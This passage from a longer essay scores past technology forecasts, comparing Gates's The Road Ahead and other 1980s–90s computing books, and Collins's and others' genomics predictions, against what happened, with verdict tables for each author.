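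Most of Gates's predictions have no date of their own, but his final chapter gives one. In the passage that Elon University records from page 273, he expected the first signs of an "information highway" in the United States by the millennium and widespread effects within a decade. He expected "virtually everything" in the book to be broadly available in developed countries within 20 years, which makes 2015 the deadline for any product or service he described without a date. The deadline is for availability, so it is a fairer test of his predictions about devices than of his ideas about how people would live.

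The twelve statements in the table cover the book's main subjects, but they are not a random sample, so the six hits can't be used to estimate the hit rate of the whole book.

| Gates's forecast | Kind | Due by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signs of the highway appear in the US | Adoption | 2000 | About 124 million Americans were online in 2000 | True |
| The full highway is unlikely to reach homes for at least a decade | Adoption | 2005 | Netflix began streaming video in 2007 | True |
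| A pocket computer handles mail, maps, games and photos | Capability | 2015 | Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007 | True |
| Viewers choose any programme at any time | Capability | 2015 | Netflix offered this from 2007 | True |
| Small, cheap cameras allow video meetings from a PC | Capability | 2015 | Webcams cost under $30 by 2010 | True |
| Pocket computers make it easy to pay in shops | Capability | 2015 | Apple Pay started in 2014, but many shops did not accept it | Weakly true |
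| Pocket computers replace tickets and keys and end airport queues | Adoption | 2015 | Phones held boarding passes, but the queues remained | Weakly false |
| Receiving video on a mobile device is expensive and unusual | Adoption | 2015 | It was commonplace by 2010 | False |
| Software agents learn a user's needs as a human assistant does | Capability | 2015 | Gates wrote in 2020 that they did not yet do so | False |
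| Substantial shifts begin in where people work and live | Social effect | 2005 | About 9 million Americans worked mainly from home in 2019, against 7 million "telecommuters" in 1994 | Weakly false |
| Home working relieves pressure on cities | Social effect | 2015 | Gates said in 2020 that cities had not changed in this way | False |
| Programs with some elements of human intelligence are unlikely in Gates's lifetime | Capability | His lifetime | They exist, and Gates is 71 | False |

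The pocket computer, which Gates called the "wallet PC", is the book's best prediction. It would show messages and schedules, send e-mail, play games and hold thousands of family photos. Elon University's entry on navigation also lists satellite positioning, colour maps and a voice that announces the next freeway exit. The owner could ask for the nearest open Chinese restaurant. Some models would have cameras and heart-rate sensors, according to Elon University's entry on accessories. The iPhone arrived 12 years after the book and eight years before the deadline.

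It is difficult to judge how hard this was to foresee. IBM began selling a phone with a touch screen, a calendar and e-mail in 1994, and GeekWire (2025) recalls that some in the industry criticized the book for telling them things they already knew. But a reviewer in The New York Review of Books in February 1996 thought the wallet PC combined small extensions of existing products with "unlikely technological leaps". The reviewer expected reliable handwriting and speech recognition to stay five or ten years away for decades. Gates was closer to the truth than this reviewer, who had worked with computers and written about them for nearly twenty years.

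Predicting the device correctly did not help Microsoft much. GeekWire explains that the company first tried to shrink the PC, and that by the time it changed course, Apple and Google were on their way to dominating the market.

Gates also underestimated the wireless networks that would make phones so useful. He thought that wired connections would keep far greater bandwidth unless there was a major breakthrough, and that mobile video would therefore be rare. Tom McNichol, who scored eight of the book's forecasts in The Atlantic's *Bill Gates* (2010), agreed that most wired networks were still faster. But people cared more about having access everywhere than about speed. Gates's forecasts that the same device would serve as a digital wallet, ticket and door key were partly right, because they also required shops, airports and landlords to install new equipment.

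### Agents and human-like AI

Gates was too early on software agents. He expected programs to remember what a user had done, find patterns and grow more useful over the months, as a new assistant does. Elon University's entry gives the example of sending a memo to everybody who ought to see it, which an experienced assistant can do and a new one cannot. In 2020 Gates admitted that he had probably been too optimistic, and GeekWire reported his view that Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana were still far from the rich experience he had imagined. By 2025, about ten years after the forecast's deadline, Microsoft, Salesforce and many other companies were deploying agents, and Microsoft's head of AI was calling long-term memory a key next step.

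Gates made the opposite mistake about AI in general. He believed that programs would eventually recreate some elements of human intelligence, but wrote, "I don't think it's likely to happen in my lifetime". He pointed out that every earlier prediction of major advances had been too optimistic. Thirty years later, according to GeekWire, he was calling AI the biggest technological advance of his lifetime. He had committed himself only to a probability below 50%, so he deserves a smaller penalty than someone who ruled it out. The squared gap between his forecast and the outcome is 0.49 if he meant 30%, and 0.90 if he meant 5%.

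These two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because Gates promised such an assistant within 20 years but doubted that he would live to see the ability it required. An assistant cannot work out who should see a memo without understanding a good deal about the memo and the people in the office. Useful agents arrived only when language models could handle such tasks.

### Remote work and cities

In a passage that Elon University quotes from his book's chapter on business, Gates wrote that more than 7 million Americans telecommuted in 1994, using phones, faxes and e-mail instead of travelling to the office every day. He predicted in the same chapter that "substantial shifts" in where people work and live would begin within ten years. But he expected all the major changes to take decades, because people are reluctant to alter familiar patterns.

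That caution was wise. About 9 million Americans worked mainly from home in 2019. The comparison with 1994 is rough, because the earlier count probably included some people who worked at home only one or two days a week and the 2019 figure leaves them out, but it shows no great shift in 25 years. The pandemic then roughly tripled the number, to about 28 million in 2021. GeekWire quotes Gates's prediction that companies might need fewer offices, with several people sharing a cubicle, and compares it to a modern report on commercial property.

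Stoll doubted that "minions working from home" would replace offices. In a remark collected in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, he argued that working from home isolates people and reduces their loyalty, and might suit only jobs such as data entry or telephone sales. His prediction was more accurate than Gates's until 2020, but the pandemic showed that he was wrong about which jobs people could do at home.

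Gates also predicted that remote work would change cities. The highway would reduce the drawbacks of living elsewhere and "liberate" people who wanted to leave, according to Elon University's database. If many skilled workers then dispersed, companies would have to get better at employing people remotely, which would encourage still more of them to move. Elon University records this as a conditional forecast, and the condition was not met. But Gates also predicted unconditionally that working from home would help relieve pressure on urban areas, according to Elon University's entry on the benefits of the new technology. In 2020, he accepted that the effect on cities had not happened. Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on "The Road Ahead"* adds that cities had, if anything, become less affordable.

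### The information highway and the internet

The hardback of *The Road Ahead* treated the internet as a precursor to the highway, Gates's term for a future high-capacity network that would carry video and every other kind of information into homes. The book lists PCs, CD-ROMs, telephone networks and cable systems as other precursors, and it mentions the World Wide Web on only four of its 286 pages. In the foreword, which Elon University quotes, Gates wrote that he was surprised by how many people misunderstood the technology, including those who thought the highway was "simply today's Internet".

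Gates had taken a different view in a memo to his staff on 26 May 1995, six months before the book's publication. The memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", became public a few years later in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, according to The 1995 Blog (2020). In it he called the internet the most important single development since the IBM PC of 1981 (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Gates (1995) wrote that he had gone through "several stages of increasing my views of its importance" and now ranked the internet above the graphical user interface, the windows and icons on which Microsoft had built much of its business.

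The memo also explains better than the book how the network would grow. Gates told his staff that the internet had "bootstrapped itself": more users attracted more content, which attracted more users. In the book, he started from the cost of construction. Elon University quotes an estimate from the book that connecting one appliance in each of 100 million American homes would cost about $1,200 a home, or $120 billion. Gates thought nobody would invest that much until the technology clearly worked and consumers would pay enough for it. The internet avoided this problem by spreading over ordinary phone lines, so tens of millions of people were using it before most homes had a fast connection.

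The memo and the book partly agree. In the memo Gates also expected new high-capacity networks, paid for by video, to connect to the internet. He predicted that low-cost communication would reach most businesses and homes within a decade. This was correct for the United States, where more than half of homes had internet access by 2003. In the book he accepted that readers could think of the internet as the beginning of the highway, and a faster internet did become something very like it. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates* suggests that McNichol may have taken the passage too literally when he counted it as a wrong prediction.

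But the hardback misled its readers, who might have waited for a cable company to bring a new box for the television. The memo would have pointed them to websites and browsers. Luu's high opinion of Microsoft's leaders as forecasters rests on their internal documents, and in this case the memo was clearly a better guide than the book.

Part of the gap was due to timing. The New York Review's critic recalled that when Gates signed the contract, about two years before publication, industry analysts expected games consoles, computers and cable television to merge. The book was due in late 1994 and came out a year late. McNichol also suspected wishful thinking, since a decentralized network that Gates could not control threatened Microsoft's software sales. Microsoft had been counting on people reaching the highway through its own online service, MSN. Both explanations are plausible, but the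 delay cannot explain the whole gap, because the memo shows that Gates had changed his mind by May.

Gates and Rinearson soon revised *The Road Ahead*, going over every sentence, rewriting whole chapters and adding 20,000 words for the 1996 paperback. Rinearson told GeekWire that the word "internet" had appeared only a couple of times in the hardback, though he may have been exaggerating. The paperback kept most of the predictions about devices and daily life. The hardback is the better test of Gates's foresight about the internet, since by 1996 he was largely describing a change that had already begun.

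### Evans, Negroponte, Dertouzos and Stoll

The second table is also a sample. Evans's forecasts come from two summaries. *The Mighty Micro* (2017), a blog post named after the book, lists four predictions for 2000, and Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)* gives the forecasts about storage and working hours. Three of Dertouzos's forecasts come from the publisher's description, reprinted by the bookseller Banana Books, and the fourth comes from a scene in the book retold in Teuthorn's *What will be* (1998). A summary can make a forecast more or less precise than the original, so the verdicts on Evans and Dertouzos are rougher than those on Gates.

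| Author | Forecast | Kind | Due by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | A whole library fits in the space of one book | Capability | 2001 | The first iPod (2001) held 5 gigabytes, enough for about 5,000 books of plain text | True |
| Evans | AI makes dramatic advances | Capability | 2000 | Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, but "dramatic" has no clear test | Cannot decide |
| Evans | Print is virtually obsolete | Adoption | 2000 | Offices were using more paper than before | False |
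| Evans | Computers begin to supplant schools and teachers | Adoption | 2000 | Teachers still taught nearly all children in schools | False |
| Evans | Coins and notes have almost vanished | Adoption | 2000 | Debit cards overtook cash in Britain only in 2017 | False |
| Evans | People work 20 hours a week and retire at 50 | Social effect | 2001 | Full-time employees in Britain worked nearly 40 hours | False |
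| Negroponte | A billion people are connected to the internet | Adoption | 2000 | About 413 million were | False |
| Negroponte | More people are entertained by the internet than by the TV networks | Adoption | 2000 | Most homes had slow connections, and YouTube did not open until 2005 | False |
| Negroponte | Americans spend more hours online than watching network TV | Adoption | 2005 | Streaming overtook traditional TV only in the early 2020s | Weakly false |
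| Negroponte | Voice is the main way to communicate with software agents | Capability | 2015 | Siri took spoken orders from 2011, but people mostly typed and tapped | Weakly false |
| Negroponte | There are cases of digital vandalism, piracy and data theft | Social effect | 2005 | Tens of millions of people were swapping songs on Napster by 2001 | True |
| Dertouzos | People phone, check e-mail and pay bills through a "bodynet" as they walk | Capability | None | Smartphones did this from about 2007 | True |
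| Dertouzos | All music, film and text ever produced is available on demand at home | Capability | None | Catalogues are huge, but much is missing | Weakly false |
| Dertouzos | People take calls and watch TV through "magic glasses" | Capability | None | Google launched Glass in 2013 and withdrew it | Weakly false |
| Dertouzos | Unequal infrastructure widens the gap between rich and poor | Social effect | None | One in five people in Africa was online in 2015, which does not measure the gap in wealth | Cannot decide |
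| Stoll | The telephone will not merge with the computer | Capability | None | The iPhone merged them in 2007 | False |
| Stoll | Video on demand will remain a dream | Capability | None | Netflix began streaming in 2007 | False |
| Stoll | Corner video shops will not disappear | Adoption | None | Blockbuster went from over 9,000 shops to bankruptcy in 2010 | False |
| Stoll | Newspapers will not disappear | Adoption | None | Circulation has more than halved in most rich countries since 2000, but they survive | Weakly true |
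| Stoll | Obscurity and cost will protect privacy | Social effect | None | Companies now track billions of people cheaply | False |
| Stoll | Somebody will work out how to charge for information online | Adoption | 2005 | *The Wall Street Journal* was charging by 1997 | True |

Negroponte's clearest numerical prediction, which he called "my guess", was that a billion people would be connected by 2000 (quoted in *Nicholas Negroponte*). That was far too high. Our World in Data's *The Internet’s history has just begun* puts the number that year at 413 million. TechCentral (2015), citing the International Telecommunication Union, gives 400 million, and Quartz gives 361 million. The total passed a billion in 2005, five years later than he guessed.

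Quartz estimates that the internet had about 14 million users in 1993. The number grew by about 60% a year until 2000, but reaching the billion users Negroponte forecast would have taken about 84% a year. Few people overestimated the growth as he did, since Quartz also reports that it beat most projections. Internet News' *Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte* (1999) reports that he repeated the figure at a Boston conference in March 1999, along with a forecast of $1 trillion in online commerce.

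In three of his predictions, Negroponte was no more accurate when he sounded more confident. He called the billion users a guess. Mumbrella's *14 years on, Negroponte was right about most things* quotes him as "convinced" that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours online than with network television, and as thinking it "certain" that voice would be the main link between people and their agents. None of the three predictions came true on time, but three are too few to show whether his confidence generally matched his accuracy.

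Nicholas Negroponte's reputation for foresight rests on predictions he did not date, such as television on demand and the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to each reader. Mumbrella's writer bought *Being Digital* second-hand, hoping to laugh at it, but was impressed. In Corporate Board Member's *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, Negroponte recalled the president of MIT remarking on how little in the book was new, and said he had been "describing where I was living at the time". He could learn what was coming from the prototypes he saw every day, but not how many people would want it or when.

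Evans also predicted devices well, but he was further off on how soon society would change. The US edition's cover listed pocket diagnostic aids for doctors, toys that respond to speech and robots to cut the lawn, all expected within the reader's lifetime. Gizmodo reprints the list, and versions of all three are now on sale. Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools* summarizes his argument that the microprocessor would amplify brain power as the steam engine had amplified muscle power, and would change society as radically. This analogy gave him no basis for predicting when the changes would come. He allowed that they might take a decade or so longer than he expected, but even in 2010 people still used cash, printed books and schools.

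Dertouzos avoided this problem by giving hardly any dates. His publisher advertised a vision of "the next decade" and of the next century, and in a passage recorded by Elon University he wrote of changes over "the next several decades". Forecasts without a clear deadline can't be proved wrong, so his four statements do not count towards a hit rate, though his bodynet describes the smartphone as well as Gates's wallet PC does.

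Stoll's denials have the opposite problem, because a prediction that something will never happen can fail at any time but can never be confirmed. Most of the lines quoted against him, including his dismissal of the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, come from a Newsweek column that appeared at about the same time as *Silicon Snake Oil*. But The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) finds even worse ones in the book. Someone scoring his predictions in 2005 would have been kinder, since video shops were still common, Netflix was still posting discs, and only a minority of people carried a phone that was also a computer. When predictions have no dates, a sceptic's record gets worse with time while an enthusiast's improves. Stoll later took the failure well, writing that few of his "many mistakes, flubs, and howlers" had been so public.

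### Devices, customers and society

Twenty-four of the statements in the two tables have some kind of deadline. Of these, five of the nine about capability were true or mostly true, compared with three of the eleven about adoption and one of the four about social effects. The sample is small and half the statements come from Gates, but the results are consistent with Wise's finding that Americans before 1940 predicted technologies better than they predicted the technologies' effects.

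Authors could use Moore's law to predict when new devices would arrive. According to the New York Review critic, another twelve years of it would make computers about 250 times as powerful for the same money. Gates could see from this that a pocket computer would become affordable, and Rinearson told GeekWire that Gates also expected communication to become nearly free. But Gates was too cautious about the cost of mobile video, and he could not use the price trend to predict when software would be able to act like an assistant.

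Customers did not adopt new services on a predictable schedule, as video on demand shows. In a 1995 remark collected by Elon University, Negroponte predicted that it would replace cassette rentals by 2005. Gates called it "an obvious development" and effectively gave it until 2015, while Stoll expected it to remain a dream. Blockbuster was near its peak in the early 2000s and went bankrupt in 2010, so Gates's timing was the most accurate of the three. However, according to Quartz, he expected cable and telephone companies to lead the change. Netflix, which did not exist in 1995, got there first.

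Some of Gates's ideas became possible but found almost no customers. He imagined people watching by video as a florist arranged their bouquet, and asking for fresh anemones in place of wilting roses. McNichol questioned how a busy florist would find time for this on Mother's Day. GeekWire judged the book far more favourably than McNichol did, but agreed that most of its wrong predictions were about human behaviour.

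The social forecasts were wrong even where the authors had the technology right. Gates expected e-mail to eliminate the need for many meetings and thought that information overload "needn't be a problem". By 2010, according to McNichol, nearly 40% of workers were spending at least two hours a day on e-mail, and some companies were holding more meetings to cut down on e-mail. On privacy, Gates thought that people would be able to keep their homes free from interruptions, and Stoll thought that tracing anyone would be too much trouble. Negroponte correctly expected abuses, but he predicted only that there would be "cases", which was easy to get right.

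Gates warned in the book's final chapter that the network could let people scatter into "a million mediated communities", though it could also draw them together. He did not predict which would happen, and in 2020 he admitted that he had not anticipated how many people would filter out opposing views and harden their own. Rinearson was struck by the same omission when he reread the book. He told GeekWire that they had written about how good it would be when anyone could reach an audience, without thinking enough about the harm it might do.

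## How well did genomics books foresee medicine?

The scientists who made DNA easy to read expected the price of reading it to fall more slowly than it did, and the medical benefits to arrive sooner. A genome is an organism's complete DNA. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. Sequencing means reading their order. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003.

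Several people who built the field also wrote about its future for general readers. Walter Gilbert shared a Nobel Prize for a method of sequencing DNA, and Leroy Hood's group developed an automated sequencer. Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, led the US part of the Human Genome Project from 1993. Craig Venter's company, Celera Genomics, competed with the project, and George Church of Harvard had worked on sequencing methods since the 1980s.

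### Gilbert's compact disc and Hood's preventive drug

Hood and the historian Daniel Kevles edited *The Code of Codes* (1992), a collection of essays about the project. In his chapter, "A Vision of the Grail", Gilbert imagined people one day holding up a CD of their DNA sequence and saying, "Here is a human being; it's me!" (quoted in *The New Atlantis*, 2010).

Gilbert gave no date for his forecast, but he was right that a genome could fit on a CD. Each base takes two bits, so 3 billion of them fill 750 megabytes. A standard CD holds about 700, so mild compression would be enough. Software can save far more space by recording only where a person differs from a reference sequence. Any two copies of the genome differ at about 3 million places, according to Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA,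 received his own genome on DVD in 2007.

The second half of his sentence was more doubtful. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, objected that DNA does not determine an organism by itself. A fruit fly's left and right sides have the same genes and environment, he noted, yet chance events during development make them differ in their number of sensory hairs as much as one fly differs from another. Gilbert had acknowledged some limits in an earlier article, *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing*, where he wrote that the sequence alone would not tell biologists what the genes were or how they worked. He also estimated that humans have 100,000 to 300,000 genes, but the true figure for protein-coding genes is about 20,000.

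Hood's chapter, "Biology and Medicine in the Twenty-First Century", was about the medicine that might follow. In a later interview, Discover's *The Gene Doctor Will See You Soon*, he gave the example of a woman whose genome might show an 80% chance of breast cancer by age 50. A preventive drug taken from age 40 would cut that chance to 2%. Doctors can now identify women with a very high inherited risk, but preventive drugs such as tamoxifen reduce the risk by about half at best, and only surgery comes close to the protection Hood described.

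### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked how much its centres spent to sequence a human-sized genome. The cost fell from $95.3 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, or by a factor of about 180,000. If it had followed Moore's law, it would have fallen only to about $78,000.

The cost of sequencing fell unevenly. Between September 2001 and October 2007, it halved about every 20 months. The sequencing centres then switched to a new generation of machines, and for the next four years the cost halved about every five months. From October 2015 to May 2022, halving took more than five years.

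Around 2000, Collins predicted that a complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030, according to the trade magazine GEN, which asked experts to review his forecasts about 20 years later. His guess was sensible, since extending the trend from 2001 to 2007 gives a date of about 2028. In NHGRI's series, the cost first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, 11 years before Collins's deadline, because of a sudden drop that nobody could have predicted from the earlier data.

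He then overcorrected slightly: in April 2010, when a genome cost about $31,500, he expected the price to drop below $1,000 within three to five years. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, claimed to have reached that price in 2014, but NHGRI's centres were still spending $1,245 per genome in October 2015. By 2024 Illumina was claiming $200, according to Front Line Genomics.

Collins and his colleagues also forecast their own project well. They originally planned to finish in 2005 for $3 billion. By the late 1990s they had spent about $1.8 billion and sequenced only 3% of the genome. *The Human Genome Project*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes doubts about the deadline. In 1999 Collins promised the full sequence by 2003, and the project delivered it that year for about $2.7 billion.

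None of these prices covers working out what a genome means medically. NHGRI's series excludes finding the variants in a person's genome and interpreting them, which is the part a patient needs.

### Collins's forecasts for 2010 and 2020

Collins's trade book, *The Language of Life* (2010), presents personalized medicine as a revolution already under way and advises readers on how to join it, for example by compiling a family health history. His forecasts for specific dates are clearest in his articles and talks from around 2000, when the first draft of the human genome was announced. A few months after the book came out, Collins reprinted six predictions he had made for 2010 in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats".

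These predictions were easier to make than they look. One was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, which it already was. Another was that doctors would be able to reduce the risk of several genetic conditions, but Collins had already named three treatable ones in 1999. He also predicted that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, which Congress did in 2008, but the genome project's own workshops had already been urging a ban.

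His claim about family doctors is the hardest to accept. He had predicted that many primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine. But in the same article he wrote that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". A 2010 blog post, *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction*, disputed his verdict at the time. About a decade later, the genetics educator Laura Hercher told GEN that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results.

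Collins left out other forecasts for the same year. IOL quoted him as expecting that by 2010 scientists would have found the hereditary contributions to most common diseases. GEN lists a prediction that gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or altering genes, would succeed for a few conditions by then. The most detailed picture comes from a lecture to Massachusetts doctors, which Collins published as the article *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999).

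The lecture describes a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. The results show a 70% lifetime risk of coronary artery disease, two and a half times the average, and a 40% risk of lung cancer, six times the average. His doctor chooses preventive drugs to suit his genes, which reduce his heart risk to normal. Frightened by the lung cancer result, he quits smoking. Collins called the case hypothetical, but he used it to show doctors how genetics would affect their daily practice.

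In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article adapted from a 2001 paper for doctors, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian made three larger predictions for 2020 about drugs and cancer.

| Forecast | Due by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full human sequence is finished | 2003 | The project announced it in April 2003 | True |
| Predictive genetic tests exist for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them, but many predicted poorly | Weakly true |
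| Doctors can reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Screening and surgery helped people with inherited breast and colon cancer risks | True |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Most had little training in it and seldom used it | Weakly false |
| Genetic testing of embryos is widely available and fiercely debated | 2010 | Clinics in many countries offered it, amid argument | True |
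| The United States bans genetic discrimination | 2010 | A 2008 law covers jobs and health insurance, though not life insurance | True |
| Access to genetic medicine remains unequal | 2010 | It did | True |
| Scientists uncover the hereditary contributions to most common diseases | 2010 | They had explained only a small fraction | False |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | Small trials had helped some patients, but the first US approval for an inherited disease came in 2017 | Cannot decide |
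| Doctors choose preventive heart drugs by a patient's genes | 2010 | They used cholesterol, blood pressure and age | False |
| A genome costs less than $1,000 (forecast of 2010) | 2015 | $1,245 at NHGRI's centres, though Illumina claimed $1,000 in 2014 | Weakly true |
| Testing for drug response is standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | It remained relatively rare | Weakly false |
| New gene-based drugs arrive for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | The best examples treated other conditions, such as high cholesterol | Weakly false |
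| Doctors profile every tumour and match treatment to it | 2020 | They did this for some cancers | Weakly false |
| A genome costs less than $1,000 (forecast of about 2000) | 2030 | $989 in February 2019 | True |

Eight of the 15 forecasts were true or mostly true, although this is not a random sample. The eight include all three forecasts about sequencing and five of the six medical and legal forecasts that Collins chose to review in 2010. None of the other six forecasts, which include all three for 2020, was true or mostly true. Someone who saw only Collins's own list would have thought he was much better at forecasting medicine than he was.

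The score can depend on the wording here too. Collins said he was reproducing his 2010 list verbatim, but two months later the slides in Collins (2010), in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, listed "reasonably effective" federal solutions on discrimination and privacy instead of a ban. The slides for 2020 also omit the claim that doctors would profile "every" tumour, so a scorer who used that version might well mark the cancer forecast weakly true. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who runs a sequencing company, told GEN that the forecast was more accurate than Collins probably realized, because doctors routinely choose drugs by the mutations in lung, breast and colorectal tumours. He added that the number of available treatments still limited how doctors could use the results.

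### Why cheap sequencing did not bring quick cures

Common diseases involve far more genes than Collins expected. Collins and colleagues reported in their article that researchers expected "five to ten – and perhaps more" genes to contribute to diabetes. By 2024 geneticists had linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes, most with very small effects.

Collins attributed John's raised heart risk to two genes. If a typical variant multiplies risk by only 1.1, a person needs about ten more of them than average to reach two and a half times the normal risk (1.1 multiplied by itself ten times is about 2.6). Most people inherit a mixture of helpful and harmful variants that leaves them near average risk, so they learn little from a test. In *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, Wade (2010) described a study that tested whether 101 variants linked to heart disease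 could predict it in 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants had no predictive value, and asking about family history worked better.

Prediction has since improved. Researchers now add up the effects of up to millions of variants in a polygenic risk score. By 2018, in a group mostly of European ancestry, they could identify the roughly 8% of people whose risk of coronary disease was about three times that of everyone else. That is close to what Collins imagined for John, but the scores work less well for people of other ancestries, and few doctors use them routinely.

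Even a single gene can be a poor predictor of disease. Hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, mostly comes from one known mutation, and doctors can treat it by drawing blood. In 1999 Collins said it seemed ideal for mass screening but warned that many people with the mutation never become seriously ill.

Finding a gene also does not provide a treatment. Researchers have to learn what the gene does, find a way to change its effect safely, and then test the treatment on patients for years. Collins's laboratory and several others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, after a search that cost an estimated $50 million. Ten years later Collins cited sodium phenylbutyrate, then in trials, as a treatment that might follow from the discovery, but it never became standard. A combination of drugs that helps about 90% of patients reached the US market in 2019, 30 years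 after the discovery, even though cystic fibrosis is a far simpler disease than diabetes.

Even a faster case took 12 years, from 2003, when researchers linked the gene PCSK9 to high cholesterol, to 2015, when US regulators approved the first drugs against its protein. If researchers had known of such a good target for every common disease in 2001, most of the resulting drugs would still have reached patients only in the 2010s. Collins recognized this in his 1999 article, writing that gene and drug therapies would generally need "many more years of intensive research". His forecasts for testing and prescribing were much bolder because neither seemed to need new drugs.

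Those forecasts depended on doctors and insurers instead. The anti-clotting drug clopidogrel does not work properly for about 30% of Americans, according to Collins's slides, and variants of one gene explain much of this. The US drug regulator put its most serious warning on the label in 2010. Britain's health-guidance body did not recommend testing stroke patients for the variants until 2024.

Mary Relling, a hospital pharmacist, gave GEN several reasons for such delays. Doctors who have to order a test and wait for the result often just write the prescription, many doctors do not know how to act on a result, and insurers often pay poorly for testing. Testing many genes once and keeping the results on file would make more sense, since most people have at least one high-risk variant, but few hospitals did so.

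The United States also had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors, and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. As an example of what can happen without enough expert help, Hercher described women who had both breasts removed after tests found variants of unknown significance in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2. This suggests that their surgeons had overestimated the danger. Collins had foreseen the training problem in 1999, when he noted that most primary-care practitioners had never had an hour of formal instruction in genetics. He hoped a national coalition would educate them, but it ran out of money and closed in 2013.

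### Venter and Church on writing DNA

Church and the science writer Ed Regis published *Regenesis* in 2012, and Venter published *Life at the Speed of Light* in 2013. Reading DNA was cheap by then, and both books are mainly about writing it. Most of their claims are plans or scenarios without firm dates, so the table leaves them out.

Venter proposed sending the sequence of a vaccine or a virus as a computer file and rebuilding it elsewhere, which he called biological teleportation. In 2017 researchers at a company he had co-founded described a prototype that could turn such files into DNA, proteins and viruses. The COVID-19 pandemic tested the idea on a larger scale. Chinese scientists posted the virus's sequence online in January 2020, and Moderna gave the first volunteer a vaccine based on it about nine weeks later. The design travelled as data, as Venter had expected, but large factories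 still had to make the doses.

Church and Regis made bolder predictions. They described changing an organism's genetic code so that viruses could no longer use its cells to reproduce, and in 2023 Church's laboratory reported bacteria that resisted every virus tested. In their best-known passage, they suggest that a woman might give birth to a cloned Neanderthal, but only if society became comfortable with cloning, which it has not.

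*Regenesis* came out about three months before Church's laboratory and others reported using CRISPR to edit human cells. CRISPR uses a guide molecule to direct a DNA-cutting enzyme to a chosen spot, which made editing far cheaper and easier. Collins had not included it in his lists either. In his slides for 2020, he suggested that an older technique, homologous recombination, might make it safe to alter genes that children inherit. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited with CRISPR, but scientists condemned the experiment as reckless and a court sent him to prison.

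### Oversold or early?

Critics had doubts from the beginning. Lewontin argued in his 1992 review that medical geneticists had taken as their model rare disorders in which one gene has a decisive effect, such as cystic fibrosis (1 in 2,300 births) and Huntington's disease (1 in 10,000). He also thought the project's supporters had lobbied for it in order to capture large amounts of public money. His point about rare disorders was a good forecast because it identified the main reason predictions for common diseases would fail.

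In 2000, Collins said that "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" people would see "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". Joyner and Paneth's *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019) found no such transformation as 2020 approached. Venter was vaguer but even more hopeful. WORLD's *Humbled science* quotes him as saying in 2000 that there was "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", but cancer still kills about 10 million people a year.

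Collins accepted some of this, telling Reuters in *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) that people had hyped many early predictions prematurely. But he also cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. On this view, the forecasts were merely too early. Eric Green, who succeeded him at NHGRI, told GEN that bold predictions inspire researchers and give them something to measure progress against. That may be a good reason to make such predictions, but it doesn't make their dates more credible.

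Gene therapy is the best evidence for Collins's defence. US regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019, and they had approved more than a dozen by 2025. Genome-wide studies in 2007 and 2008 drew attention to a gene that turns off production of fetal haemoglobin. Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that Britain and the United States approved in late 2023, disables the switch that turns this gene on in blood cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his own mutation in about six months. These treatments are cures or close to it, but they reach few people, and Casgevy's US list price is $2.2 million.

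Other forecasts will not come true with more time. In one, John gave up smoking because of his genetic results, but trials have since found that telling people their genetic risks has little or no effect on smoking, diet or exercise. The prediction that diabetes would depend on five or ten genes was also wrong. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Joyner and Paneth traced such errors to a belief in tight causal links between DNA variants and common diseases.

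Collins also pushed back his date for the transformation. In 2000 he expected it by 2015 or 2020. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years", which meant by 2020 to 2030, five to ten years later than his earlier forecast.

One of Collins's boldest forecasts was that the average lifespan would reach 90 by 2030. He made it at a conference in Lyon, according to the Progress Educational Trust. IOL quoted him as saying that this would "perhaps" happen "if all goes well", but his slides from 2010 list the forecast without those qualifications. It is more modest than Kurzweil's failed forecast of over 100 by 2019, but life expectancy in the United States was 79 in 2024 and would have to rise by 11 years by 2030.

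## How well did robotics books foresee working robots?

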